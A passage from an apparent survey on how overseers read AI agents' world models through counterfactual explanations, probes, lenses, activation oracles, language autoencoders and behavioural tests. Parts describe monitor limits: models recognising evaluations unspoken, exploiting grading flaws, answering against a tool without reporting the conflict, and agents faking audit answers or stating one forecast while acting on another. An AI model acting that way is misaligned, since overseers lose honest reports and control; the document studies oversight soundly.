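In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to the current picture that makes the agent act differently. In one Pac-Man position, the agent didn't take the fastest path to a pill, but it did in a generated picture without the nearby ghost, which suggests it had been avoiding the ghost. When the researchers gave their generated pictures to the agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46 to 70 percent of cases.

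Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, object that a situation can look similar to the current one and still be hard or impossible to reach. Their method searches for a sequence of actions from the current state to one where the agent would make the desired choice. It prefers sequences that are short, that the agent would be likely to follow, and that still produce the desired choice despite chance events. Every situation it returned passed the check that Huber and colleagues' pictures often failed. The search needs access to the real environment or a simulator. A learned world model could replace either one, but its errors would then affect the explanation.

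Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead use videos to show how an agent behaves in unfamiliar places. A separate program moves the agent to a new part of a simple maze, and the agent then takes over. The videos came from the maze itself, not from a learned world model.

| Study | What people had to do | With the new explanations | Comparison |
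|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Identify what matters most to each of three agents | 1.65 of 3 | 0.8 of 3 without explanations |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Predict the agent's action | 76.2% | 70.9% with Huber and colleagues' method |
| Frost and colleagues | Recognise the agent's behaviour in a new room | 36.4% | 4.0% after random ordinary videos |
| Frost and colleagues | Predict whether the agent will succeed | 69.0% | 63.2% after random ordinary videos |

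The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last is not. Frost and colleagues' 36.4 percent is barely better than guessing, since people chose among three videos. The 4 percent is more striking. Those participants had watched the agent start in a familiar room, where it usually succeeded, and then had to recognise its behaviour in a room where it usually failed. The ordinary videos seem to have misled them, although all were genuine. However, each group had only ten participants.

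Better understanding did not lead to better choices between agents. Huber and colleagues asked people which agent they would pick to score more points or to survive longer, and the explanations made no significant difference to their choices. Gajcin and Dusparic found no significant advantage for their method on a similar question. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well enough to judge which strategy suits the goal. A warehouse manager deciding whether to deploy a robot would likewise need to know the warehouse's work well enough to judge whether the robot's strategy suits it.

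### Trust in wrong explanations

The higher trust that Singh and colleagues measured is good only if people would have trusted bad explanations less. Their study didn't test this because it had no group that saw wrong pictures.

Research on other kinds of AI suggests that explanations can mislead people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the result stated in its title.

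Explanations don't always increase trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), random explanations lowered people's trust in a classifier that was right 76 percent of the time, while faithful ones had no significant effect. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but explanations that contrasted the chosen action with an alternative led to more trust than full ones.

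Huber and colleagues' study comes closest to testing wrong explanations of a learning agent. One group saw pictures from an older method, which produced the intended action in only 20 to 28 percent of cases. These people still understood the agents somewhat better than those without explanations, scoring 1.18 out of 3, but they were less satisfied. Some participants complained about visible flaws in the pictures. If the pictures were more realistic, people might lose this sign that an explanation is wrong.

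None of these experiments showed people a realistic but wrong imagined future. Researchers could adapt the design of *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), in which 29 participants predicted an agent's next move with and without written explanations and said whether they thought an explanation contained fabrications. Using imagined videos instead could show whether wrong videos make people's predictions worse and whether people notice that they are wrong.

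Forecasts of rejected actions also tend to be less accurate, as with MuZero, and the error can be hard to notice. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes models that predict plausible futures but fail to distinguish actions with different consequences. For example, a robot's push may move a hidden object out of reach without changing anything in view. If the imagined videos of two pushes look the same, an overseer may conclude that the choice between them didn't matter.

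Zhou and Zhang measure this by comparing pairs of imagined futures. Their score is the probability that two futures with different outcomes are further apart in latent space than two with the same outcome, so 0.5 is chance. A Dreamer-style model scored 0.69 when pushing hidden objects and 0.67 in a maze of similar-looking corridors. Training the model to separate futures with different outcomes raised the scores to 0.84 and 0.86. Both the training and the test used outcome labels from a simulator. A real warehouse would have to get these labels from sensors or human judgements.

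### A new simulation is not a true counterfactual

Suppose the robot takes the main aisle and earns 40 points. A security camera shows that a worker stepped out of the loading door in the cross-aisle just when the robot would have passed it. An engineer runs the robot's world model from the fork to find out what would have happened if the robot had taken the cross-aisle. The model uses the usual 10 percent chance of meeting someone, so in most runs the aisle is empty and the robot earns 60. But that morning the robot would have met the worker and earned only 10.

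A true counterfactual changes the action but keeps the chance events of the real occasion, while a new simulation samples them again. The simulated average of 55 points shows that the main aisle was a poor choice given what the robot could know, and the counterfactual shows that the robot was lucky. An investigator who wants to know whether a decision caused a particular injury needs the counterfactual.

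*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls this requirement the "same-world constraint". *WhatIf* (2026) points out that DreamerV3 samples the future of each candidate action independently. DreamerV3 therefore doesn't satisfy the constraint.

Researchers often use the word "counterfactual" more loosely. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) looks for insulin doses that would have controlled a patient's blood sugar better. Its simulated alternatives start from the same state as the real record, but later chance events can differ. One of its measures counts a case as a success if at least one of a fixed number of alternatives beats the record. If repeating the original treatment beat the record half the time by chance, ten repeats would count as a success in 99.9 percent of cases.

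Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, define the stricter version by writing the next state as x′ = f(x, a, u), where u stands for all the chance in the environment. After observing a real transition o, the model works out which values of u could have produced it and applies them to the other action:

p(x′ | x, a, o) = ∫ p(u | o) · 1[x′ = f(x, a, u)] du

The observation has to contain information about the relevant chance event. The robot's trip down the main aisle gives no information about the loading door, so without the security camera the best estimate would still be a 10 percent chance of meeting someone.

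Kim and colleagues built such a model for a game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under randomly generated obstacles. They took an ordinary video model, which turns random noise into the next frame, and ran it backwards from a real frame to recover the noise. They then generated a new frame from the same noise with a different action. The error in the obstacles fell from 9.57 with ordinary predictions to 2.34, so the dinosaur jumped in nearly the same scene.

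More data can't make an ordinary world model reliable for this purpose. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that recordings of one action at a time don't determine what another action would have done on the same occasion. Suppose a left turn pushes a trolley u metres, where u is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A right turn might also push it u metres, or it might push it 1 − u metres. The recordings would look the same in both cases, because every distance from 0 to 1 metre is equally likely for either turn. But if a left turn has just pushed the trolley 0.9 metres, a right turn would have pushed it 0.9 metres in the first case and 0.1 metres in the second.

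An assumption about the physics can settle the matter. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, *Counterfactual World Models* estimates the alternative outcome as

ẑ(a′) = z + μ(a′) − μ(a)

where z is the real outcome and μ is the world model's prediction for each action from the same starting state. Suppose a model predicts that a boat heading north will travel 10 metres north, but a hidden current also carries it 3 metres east. If the model predicts 10 metres east for an eastward heading, the counterfactual estimate is 13 metres east. In four simulated environments, this correction raised the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the models explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent, without retraining.

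The correction can fail when objects collide or when a disturbance, such as a worn motor, changes the strength of the action. Those cases matter in accident investigations, and a model's accuracy on ordinary recordings won't show whether the assumption holds. Kim and colleagues prove that this ambiguity doesn't bias their method of training a policy, which can use the exact counterfactuals of any version of the environment that fits the recordings. But an investigator needs the true version to determine whether a right turn would have spared an injured worker.

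## Reading implicit world models from activations

If an agent has no separate world model, an investigator can't run one to find out what the agent expected. The agent may still predict the consequences of its actions somewhere in its activations, because training favors internal computations that improve its output. Suppose the warehouse robot has only a policy network. Choosing the right aisle depends on how likely someone is to step out of the loading door, so some combination of activations may rise and fall with that probability, though nobody designed this estimate or knows where in the network it is.

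### Probes and interventions

Researchers first use a probe to test whether a network's activations contain information about the world, then change the activations to test whether the network uses that information.

Othello-GPT is the best-known early example of both steps. In 2022, researchers trained this small language model to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, they could read from its activations which squares were empty and which colour occupied the others. When they altered the activations so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This shows that the model tracked the current board, but not that it looked ahead.

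### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for predictions about the future inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no explicit world model, yet agents of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban. Each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

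The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and trained probes to read two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never"

Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label a position only after watching the agent finish the episode. For each possible answer k, a probe computes a score wₖ · g, where g is the vector of the square's 32 activations, and it predicts the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to have computed the routes itself. It also did far better than a similar probe that received the board instead of the activations.

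The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets, often with small flaws such as a missing arrow. They also show the plan developing. In one puzzle, the agent first planned an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was impossible. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate during this extra computation.

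The interventions reuse the probe's weights. Adding wₖ to a square's numbers pushes the network towards answer k:

g′ = g + wₖ

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

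| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, so an intervention tested without a random baseline can make a network look more steerable than it is. But the probe vectors worked much better, and in the published examples the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

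The plan is therefore readable and reasonably accurate, and the agent uses it. The decoded plan covers only the two facts the researchers chose. Those facts are enough in Sokoban, where nothing happens by chance, so anyone who knows the planned moves can work out the final board. In the warehouse, a decoded route past the loading door wouldn't show whether the robot expected to meet anyone there.

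Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a small Pac-Man game and in a second type of network. Leela's policy network also looks ahead in chess without running a search. Researchers don't yet know whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models generate text one word at a time, and their basic training objective is only to predict the next word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects some rhymes before writing the line that ends with them. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break before the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit", where a feature is a pattern of activation that researchers have matched to a concept. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead.

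The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the method may have missed some plans. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests for this kind of planning and applies them to rhymes and question answering.

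A planned rhyme is a prediction about the model's own next actions. It doesn't show that the model predicts how the world will respond to them.

### Reading words the model doesn't write

A 2026 study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool that doesn't need a list of facts to look for. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in the activation h at position t affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, t′, and averages the result over a thousand texts:

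J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The researchers multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the model's ordinary output step, which gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. They then read the highest-scoring words.

For example, the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a poem, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning".

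The same study shows why researchers need to test whether the model uses a fact for each task separately. It gave Claude short passages and changed what the lens showed about their language or the length of their lines:

| Task | Does the fact appear in the lens? | Does swapping it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
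| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Hardly |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Break a new line at the right length | No | No |

Claude continued a Spanish passage in Spanish even after the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the lens with "French". An overseer who saw only the original word could easily mistake it for the reason Claude wrote in Spanish. More worryingly, in the last row, no numbers appeared in the lens, although Claude must have tracked the length of its lines somehow to break them in about the right place. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a model isn't tracking something because the lens doesn't show it.

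The basic lens also has entries only for single tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. It might show "fire" and "exit" without showing that the exit is blocked. Another weakness is that some positions in the texts add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, addressed this with the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the basic lens.

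### Descriptions in plain language

Other tools use a second language model to describe the activations of the first. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that take activations as input, in place of some words in a prompt, and answer questions about them. An overseer could ask such an oracle whether a warehouse robot's language model predicts that the robot will meet someone. In one test, the oracle has to recover a secret word from the activations of a model trained to hide it.

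An oracle's answer doesn't come with a reliable measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of obtaining one, using the secret-word test and four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. The best method was to have the oracle score every possible answer, but the overseer must first list the possibilities. For open-ended answers, the best guide was how often twenty answers to the same question agreed.

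An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds such blind spots in oracles after further training. An oracle's "no" to a question about danger is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, and a "yes" can also be weak evidence that it is present, because the question itself suggests what to say.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid asking a question. One network turns an activation h into a written description, and another turns the description back into an activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to preserve as much information as possible. The researchers measure this with the fraction of variance explained:

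FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing that average, and a score of 1 is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The missing 20 to 40 percent could matter more than its size suggests. In one experiment, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separated the part of Claude's concept representations that the Jacobian lens could read, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, from the rest. Swapping in another concept's readable part brought that concept into Claude's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest. A description can therefore explain most of the variance and still leave out what determines the behaviour, just as Dreamer's decoder can leave out the ball in Pong.

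Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also made many false claims about the text the model had read, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but claims about what the model expects to happen cannot be checked this way.

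Interventions provide some evidence. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout one description, then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Claude Opus 4.6's activations changed the planned rhyme as intended about half the time.

In one audit, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem, but Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers then used a second method, tracing how features in the network influenced the answer, and the results supported the same explanation.

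The describing network starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may partly guess what such a model would represent in a given situation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out this problem in its own system, and its experiments don't distinguish reading the activations from guessing. A plausible description is weak evidence of what the activations represent if the describing network would have produced it without them.

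### Comparison with a decoder

A decoder on an explicit world model is meant to show the whole scene, whereas a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Even when researchers look for the right fact, they may describe it in the wrong terms. For example, linear probes had trouble identifying discs in Othello-GPT as black or white, but in 2023 other researchers found that such probes worked well when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Lenses and written descriptions rely less on researchers' guesses, but they introduce the omissions and false claims described above.

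More importantly, an overseer can't run an implicit world model forward on an action of their choice, as they could with an explicit one. The Sokoban probe, for example, shows only what the agent plans to do. An intervention can put a different route into the plan, but the agent then follows it, so the intervention doesn't show what the agent would have predicted for a route it rejected. The overseer could give the agent the board that would follow a different push, but someone would first have to predict that board.

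An implicit world model can still provide better evidence than an explicit one that the agent uses its predictions to act. Changing the Sokoban agent's plan changes its moves, while DreamerV3 doesn't use the video decoded from its model to choose actions. Here, it matters more that the predictive knowledge affects the action than that it sits in a separate component.

Skeptics of explicit world models can argue that these models' latent states need the same interpretability tools as implicit ones. MuZero and TD-MPC2 have no decoder, and Dreamer's decoder can be misleading, so an auditor of these agents would also have to train probes and edit activations.

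This is true of reading the states, but an explicit model gives the auditor more ways to test what the probe finds. Suppose a probe reads from the robot's latent state whether the fire exit is blocked. The auditor can choose an action, run the dynamics function, apply the probe to the predicted state, and then carry out the action in a test warehouse to see whether the prediction was right. They would have to check that the probe works on predicted states as well as encoded ones, since the two can differ, as they did in MuZero. With an implicit model, they could usually make this comparison only for actions the agent already planned to take.

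### Limits at the scale of frontier models

Generating plain-language descriptions takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. They consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and agent audits often involve much longer ones. Each system also reads only one layer. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned those flaws, while those from a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting behaviours.

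Auditors therefore have to sample. The researchers checked 50 tokens per transcript for signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. They found such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test in writing. But in an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, they found fewer cases in the samples than in the written text.

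False alarms also become a problem at scale. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Fifty transcripts give only a rough estimate, but if the rate were 4 percent, a million conversations would produce about 40,000 flags for someone to check.

Tools that need less compute can cover more text but detect a narrower range of things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons, which need no extra training, generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

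To fully explain a frontier model's predictions, researchers would need to understand how its computations combine, as well as what its activations represent. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even readable features can have strong connections that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. These connections make the features appear to have a role they don't have. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a single-layer model.

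Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's did so a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which gives more urgent safety work as a reason, including the need to monitor reasoning that models don't write down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer who reads only its text may miss more of what led to its actions. But outside auditors often can't use any of these tools because they have no access to the model's activations.

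## Recovering a world model from behaviour alone

An auditor who can't see an agent's activations can still give it goals and watch what it chooses. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent at a varied enough set of multi-step goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of its environment, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

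### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a), and a world model here means an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to environments where the agent can do irreversible harm, such as one where a robot can break a porcelain cup and can't return to the state in which the cup was whole.

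The agent receives each goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as taking an action or reaching a state, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent succeeds)

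If a perfect agent would succeed half the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 45 percent of the time.

### The switching point

Suppose the warehouse robot accepts goals like these, and an auditor wants to recover the chance of meeting someone in the cross-aisle, which is really 10 percent. The auditor gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- flash the left lamp, then enter the cross-aisle 25 times and meet someone on at most k trips
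- flash the right lamp, then enter the cross-aisle 25 times and meet someone on more than k trips

The first action commits the robot to one option. It can't influence how often people step out of the door, so it only has to pick the likelier option:

| k | At most k meetings | More than k meetings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 92.8% | Right lamp |
| 1 | 27.1% | 72.9% | Right lamp |
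| 2 | 53.7% | 46.3% | Left lamp |
| 3 | 76.4% | 23.6% | Left lamp |

As the auditor raises k, the robot switches to the left lamp at k = 2, the median number of meetings. Dividing 2 by the 25 trips gives an estimate of 8 percent. A perfect agent would switch at the same point for any true chance between about 7 and 11 percent, so a more precise estimate requires more trips. An imperfect agent may choose the less likely option when the two are close, which makes the switching point harder to identify.

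The auditor needs only the robot's first action for each k, so the robot never has to make the trips. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model.

### Why rare hazards slip through

The theorem limits the error of each recovered probability P̂ to

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The lamp goal has a depth of 51, with one subgoal for the lamp and two for each trip. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. If the chance of a meeting is below about 2.7 percent, a perfect agent in the lamp test chooses the left lamp even at k = 0. The auditor then estimates that chance as zero, the same as for an impossible event.

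Deeper goals reduce the error and can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9 at depth 451 gives the same limit on the error as one with a δ of 0.1 at depth 51. But reducing the limit to a tenth of a percentage point for a 1 percent hazard would take goals about 22,000 subgoals deep.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a simpler kind of two-option goal is enough, and this kind may suit rare hazards better. The robot could choose between meeting someone on a single trip and making m trips in a row without meeting anyone. If the chance of a meeting is 1 percent, a perfect agent switches to the first option at m = 459. If the chance is 1.1 percent, it switches at m = 408, so the auditor could tell the two probabilities apart with goals fewer than 1,000 subgoals deep.

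However, this relies on a demanding assumption. Near the switching point, both options fail about 99 percent of the time. Because δ is measured relative to the best possible agent, the robot still has to choose well between them, and ordinary training gives it little reason to learn how.

### Agents with immediate or fixed goals

The theorem gives no useful limit at depth 1, and a second theorem in the same paper shows that no proof could give one. A robot that chooses perfectly when its goal concerns only the next state needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If both aisles carry the same risk, either choice is optimal whether that risk is 1 percent or 90 percent. The choices of such an agent therefore can't narrow down any transition probability.

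The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with one fixed goal, such as a robot trained only to deliver crates. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a rule that assigns one action to each state contains at most 46 bits of information, which is too little to determine the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The procedure needs an agent that accepts many goals, so language agents are more natural candidates than most of the game-playing programs described so far.

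### Tests on small agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment of that size, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities depended on both the agent's experience and the depth of the goals:

| Goal depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
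|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, which had tried each action only about five times per state. After 10,000 steps, agents had tried each action about 100 times per state on average. Estimating a 20 percent probability from 100 tries gives an average error of about 3 percentage points, so most of the remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned.

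Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, since real agents are also likely to fail completely at some goals.

The agents were a favourable choice, though, because each one learned an explicit table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The procedure had no access to the table, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a world model known to exist. It doesn't show that the procedure works on a network without a separate model.

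### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem requires an agent that never chooses at random and sees the whole state. Cifuentes removed both requirements. For agents that choose at random, the auditor looks for the point where the more probable choice changes. The failure rate has to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin. The guarantee is also weaker. With 25 trips and a δ of 0.1, the error limit rises from 0.11 to 0.19 for an outcome with an even chance, and from 0.02 to 0.09 for an outcome with a 1 percent chance.

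The result for hidden states covers even an agent that can't see anything, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After choosing a lamp, a blindfolded robot can move at random until it has made all 25 trips, perhaps without detecting that it has finished. It only needs to know which option is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, for example, an agent can be perfect at such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

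Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses goals about observations, in which the agent bets on whether it would observe a certain event after a given series of actions. A single bet shows only whether the agent considers the event more likely than not, so a robot that puts the chance of hearing someone at 60 percent bets the same way as one that puts it at 90 percent. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets can leave the predictions undetermined.

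The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered predictions is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average failure rate. With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.1 percent, the typical error is at most about 7 percentage points. The average failure rate is also easier to measure than the worst case, because an auditor can estimate it from a sample of goals.

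Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* takes another approach to hidden states. It assumes that the auditor can reset the environment, recreate the same history and question the agent again. This is much easier in a simulator than in a working warehouse.

### What the recovered model describes

The theorem's procedure recovers how the environment really behaves, to within the stated error. It doesn't show whether the agent plans with this knowledge or how the agent reached a particular decision. An auditor who wants to know what the agent itself expects has to assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own expectations. The same procedure then recovers those expectations, including any mistaken ones.

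Suppose the robot chooses lamps as though nobody ever stepped out of the loading door. It may predict that the door will stay shut, or it may predict that someone could step out but compare the two options badly. Its choices look the same in both cases, though probes might find the correct prediction in the second.

The recovered model also covers only what the goals test. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes two situations, such as an open fire exit and a blocked one, if its goals never depend on the difference. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that are competent with only some actions. Such an agent must have a model of those actions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it has a model of the others. These other actions may matter most to an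 overseer, since an agent is more likely to cause an accident with an action it handles badly.

An agent's past behaviour also may not show what it will do when its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two different internal models fit everything an observer could see of its choices and their results. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The first model predicts that A will work for 20 percent of these patients and B for 80 percent, while the second predicts 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Nobody can therefore tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

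Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI expects its decisions to be harmful or fair. Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, which transition probabilities alone don't determine.

### Questioning a real agent

In principle, the theorem narrows the gap between explicit and implicit world models. An overseer could extract a table of transition probabilities from a capable agent without seeing its weights, then use the table to predict the effects of any action or check the agent's plans. Richens and colleagues think this could supply the predictive models that several safety proposals need, because the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable.

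The number of questions needed is a serious obstacle because it grows with the number of attempts times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The small test environment would need about 50,000 questions at 25 attempts each. An environment with a million states and ten actions would need 250 trillion, and a more efficient search for the switching point would still need about a fifth of that. An auditor would therefore have to pick a few hazards to ask about.

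Testing what an agent has learned about a hazard also requires giving it that hazard as a goal. To recover the probability that a fast turn injures someone, the auditor would have to offer the robot the goal of injuring people on more than k of 25 turns. A well-trained agent should refuse, and the theorem would then not apply to it, because it covers only agents that pursue every goal in the test as well as they can.

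The answers are also easy to fake. The procedure records only the first action, so an agent that recognises the test can answer falsely by flashing the wrong lamp and do nothing else. The auditor could make it carry out some of its choices, but that would take many trips and could put people at risk. Bets like Nayebi's avoid asking the agent to cause harm, but a bet that the agent never has to act on is close to a stated forecast, and the agent may state one forecast and act on another.

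## Language agents that write their predictions out

An agent built on a language model can put its forecasts into words, so an overseer can read them without a decoder or a probe. Such forecasts can come about in several ways:

- The agent reasons in writing before it acts, and may predict the results of its options along the way.
- The developer's software asks a language model, in a separate call, what a particular action would lead to.
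- Developers train a second language model to predict the next state, using records of actions and their results.

A separate model call or a second model serves as an explicit world model, but an agent that reasons in writing chooses what to predict and whether to write the prediction down.

### Predicting the next screen in words

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, describes a language model that learned to predict from more than 10 million recorded interactions. It computes

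ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ)

where o stands for everything the agent has observed so far, a for its actions, including the one under consideration, and c for a prompt that describes the starting state. The forecast ô is a piece of text. If an agent runs a Python script, the model can predict the error message that appears when the computer runs out of memory. If an agent taps "Buy Now" in a phone app, the model predicts the checkout screen as HTML, which software can then display as a picture. The model covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search, phones and desktop computers.

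The model's input is structured text that lists the buttons, labels and fields on a screen, not a screenshot. A warning that appears only inside a picture may therefore be missing from both the input and the forecast.

The forecast also depends on how the prompt describes the world. If developers write that the computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, the model should predict that an installation will download normally and then fail while unpacking. This is useful for training agents on rare failures, but the forecast would be just as convincing if the prompt were wrong about the disk. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the real state may be too large to fit in a prompt, so the prompt may omit the evidence that determines the result. For example, whether an agent can safely delete a folder may depend on one line in another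 program's settings that nobody copied into the prompt.

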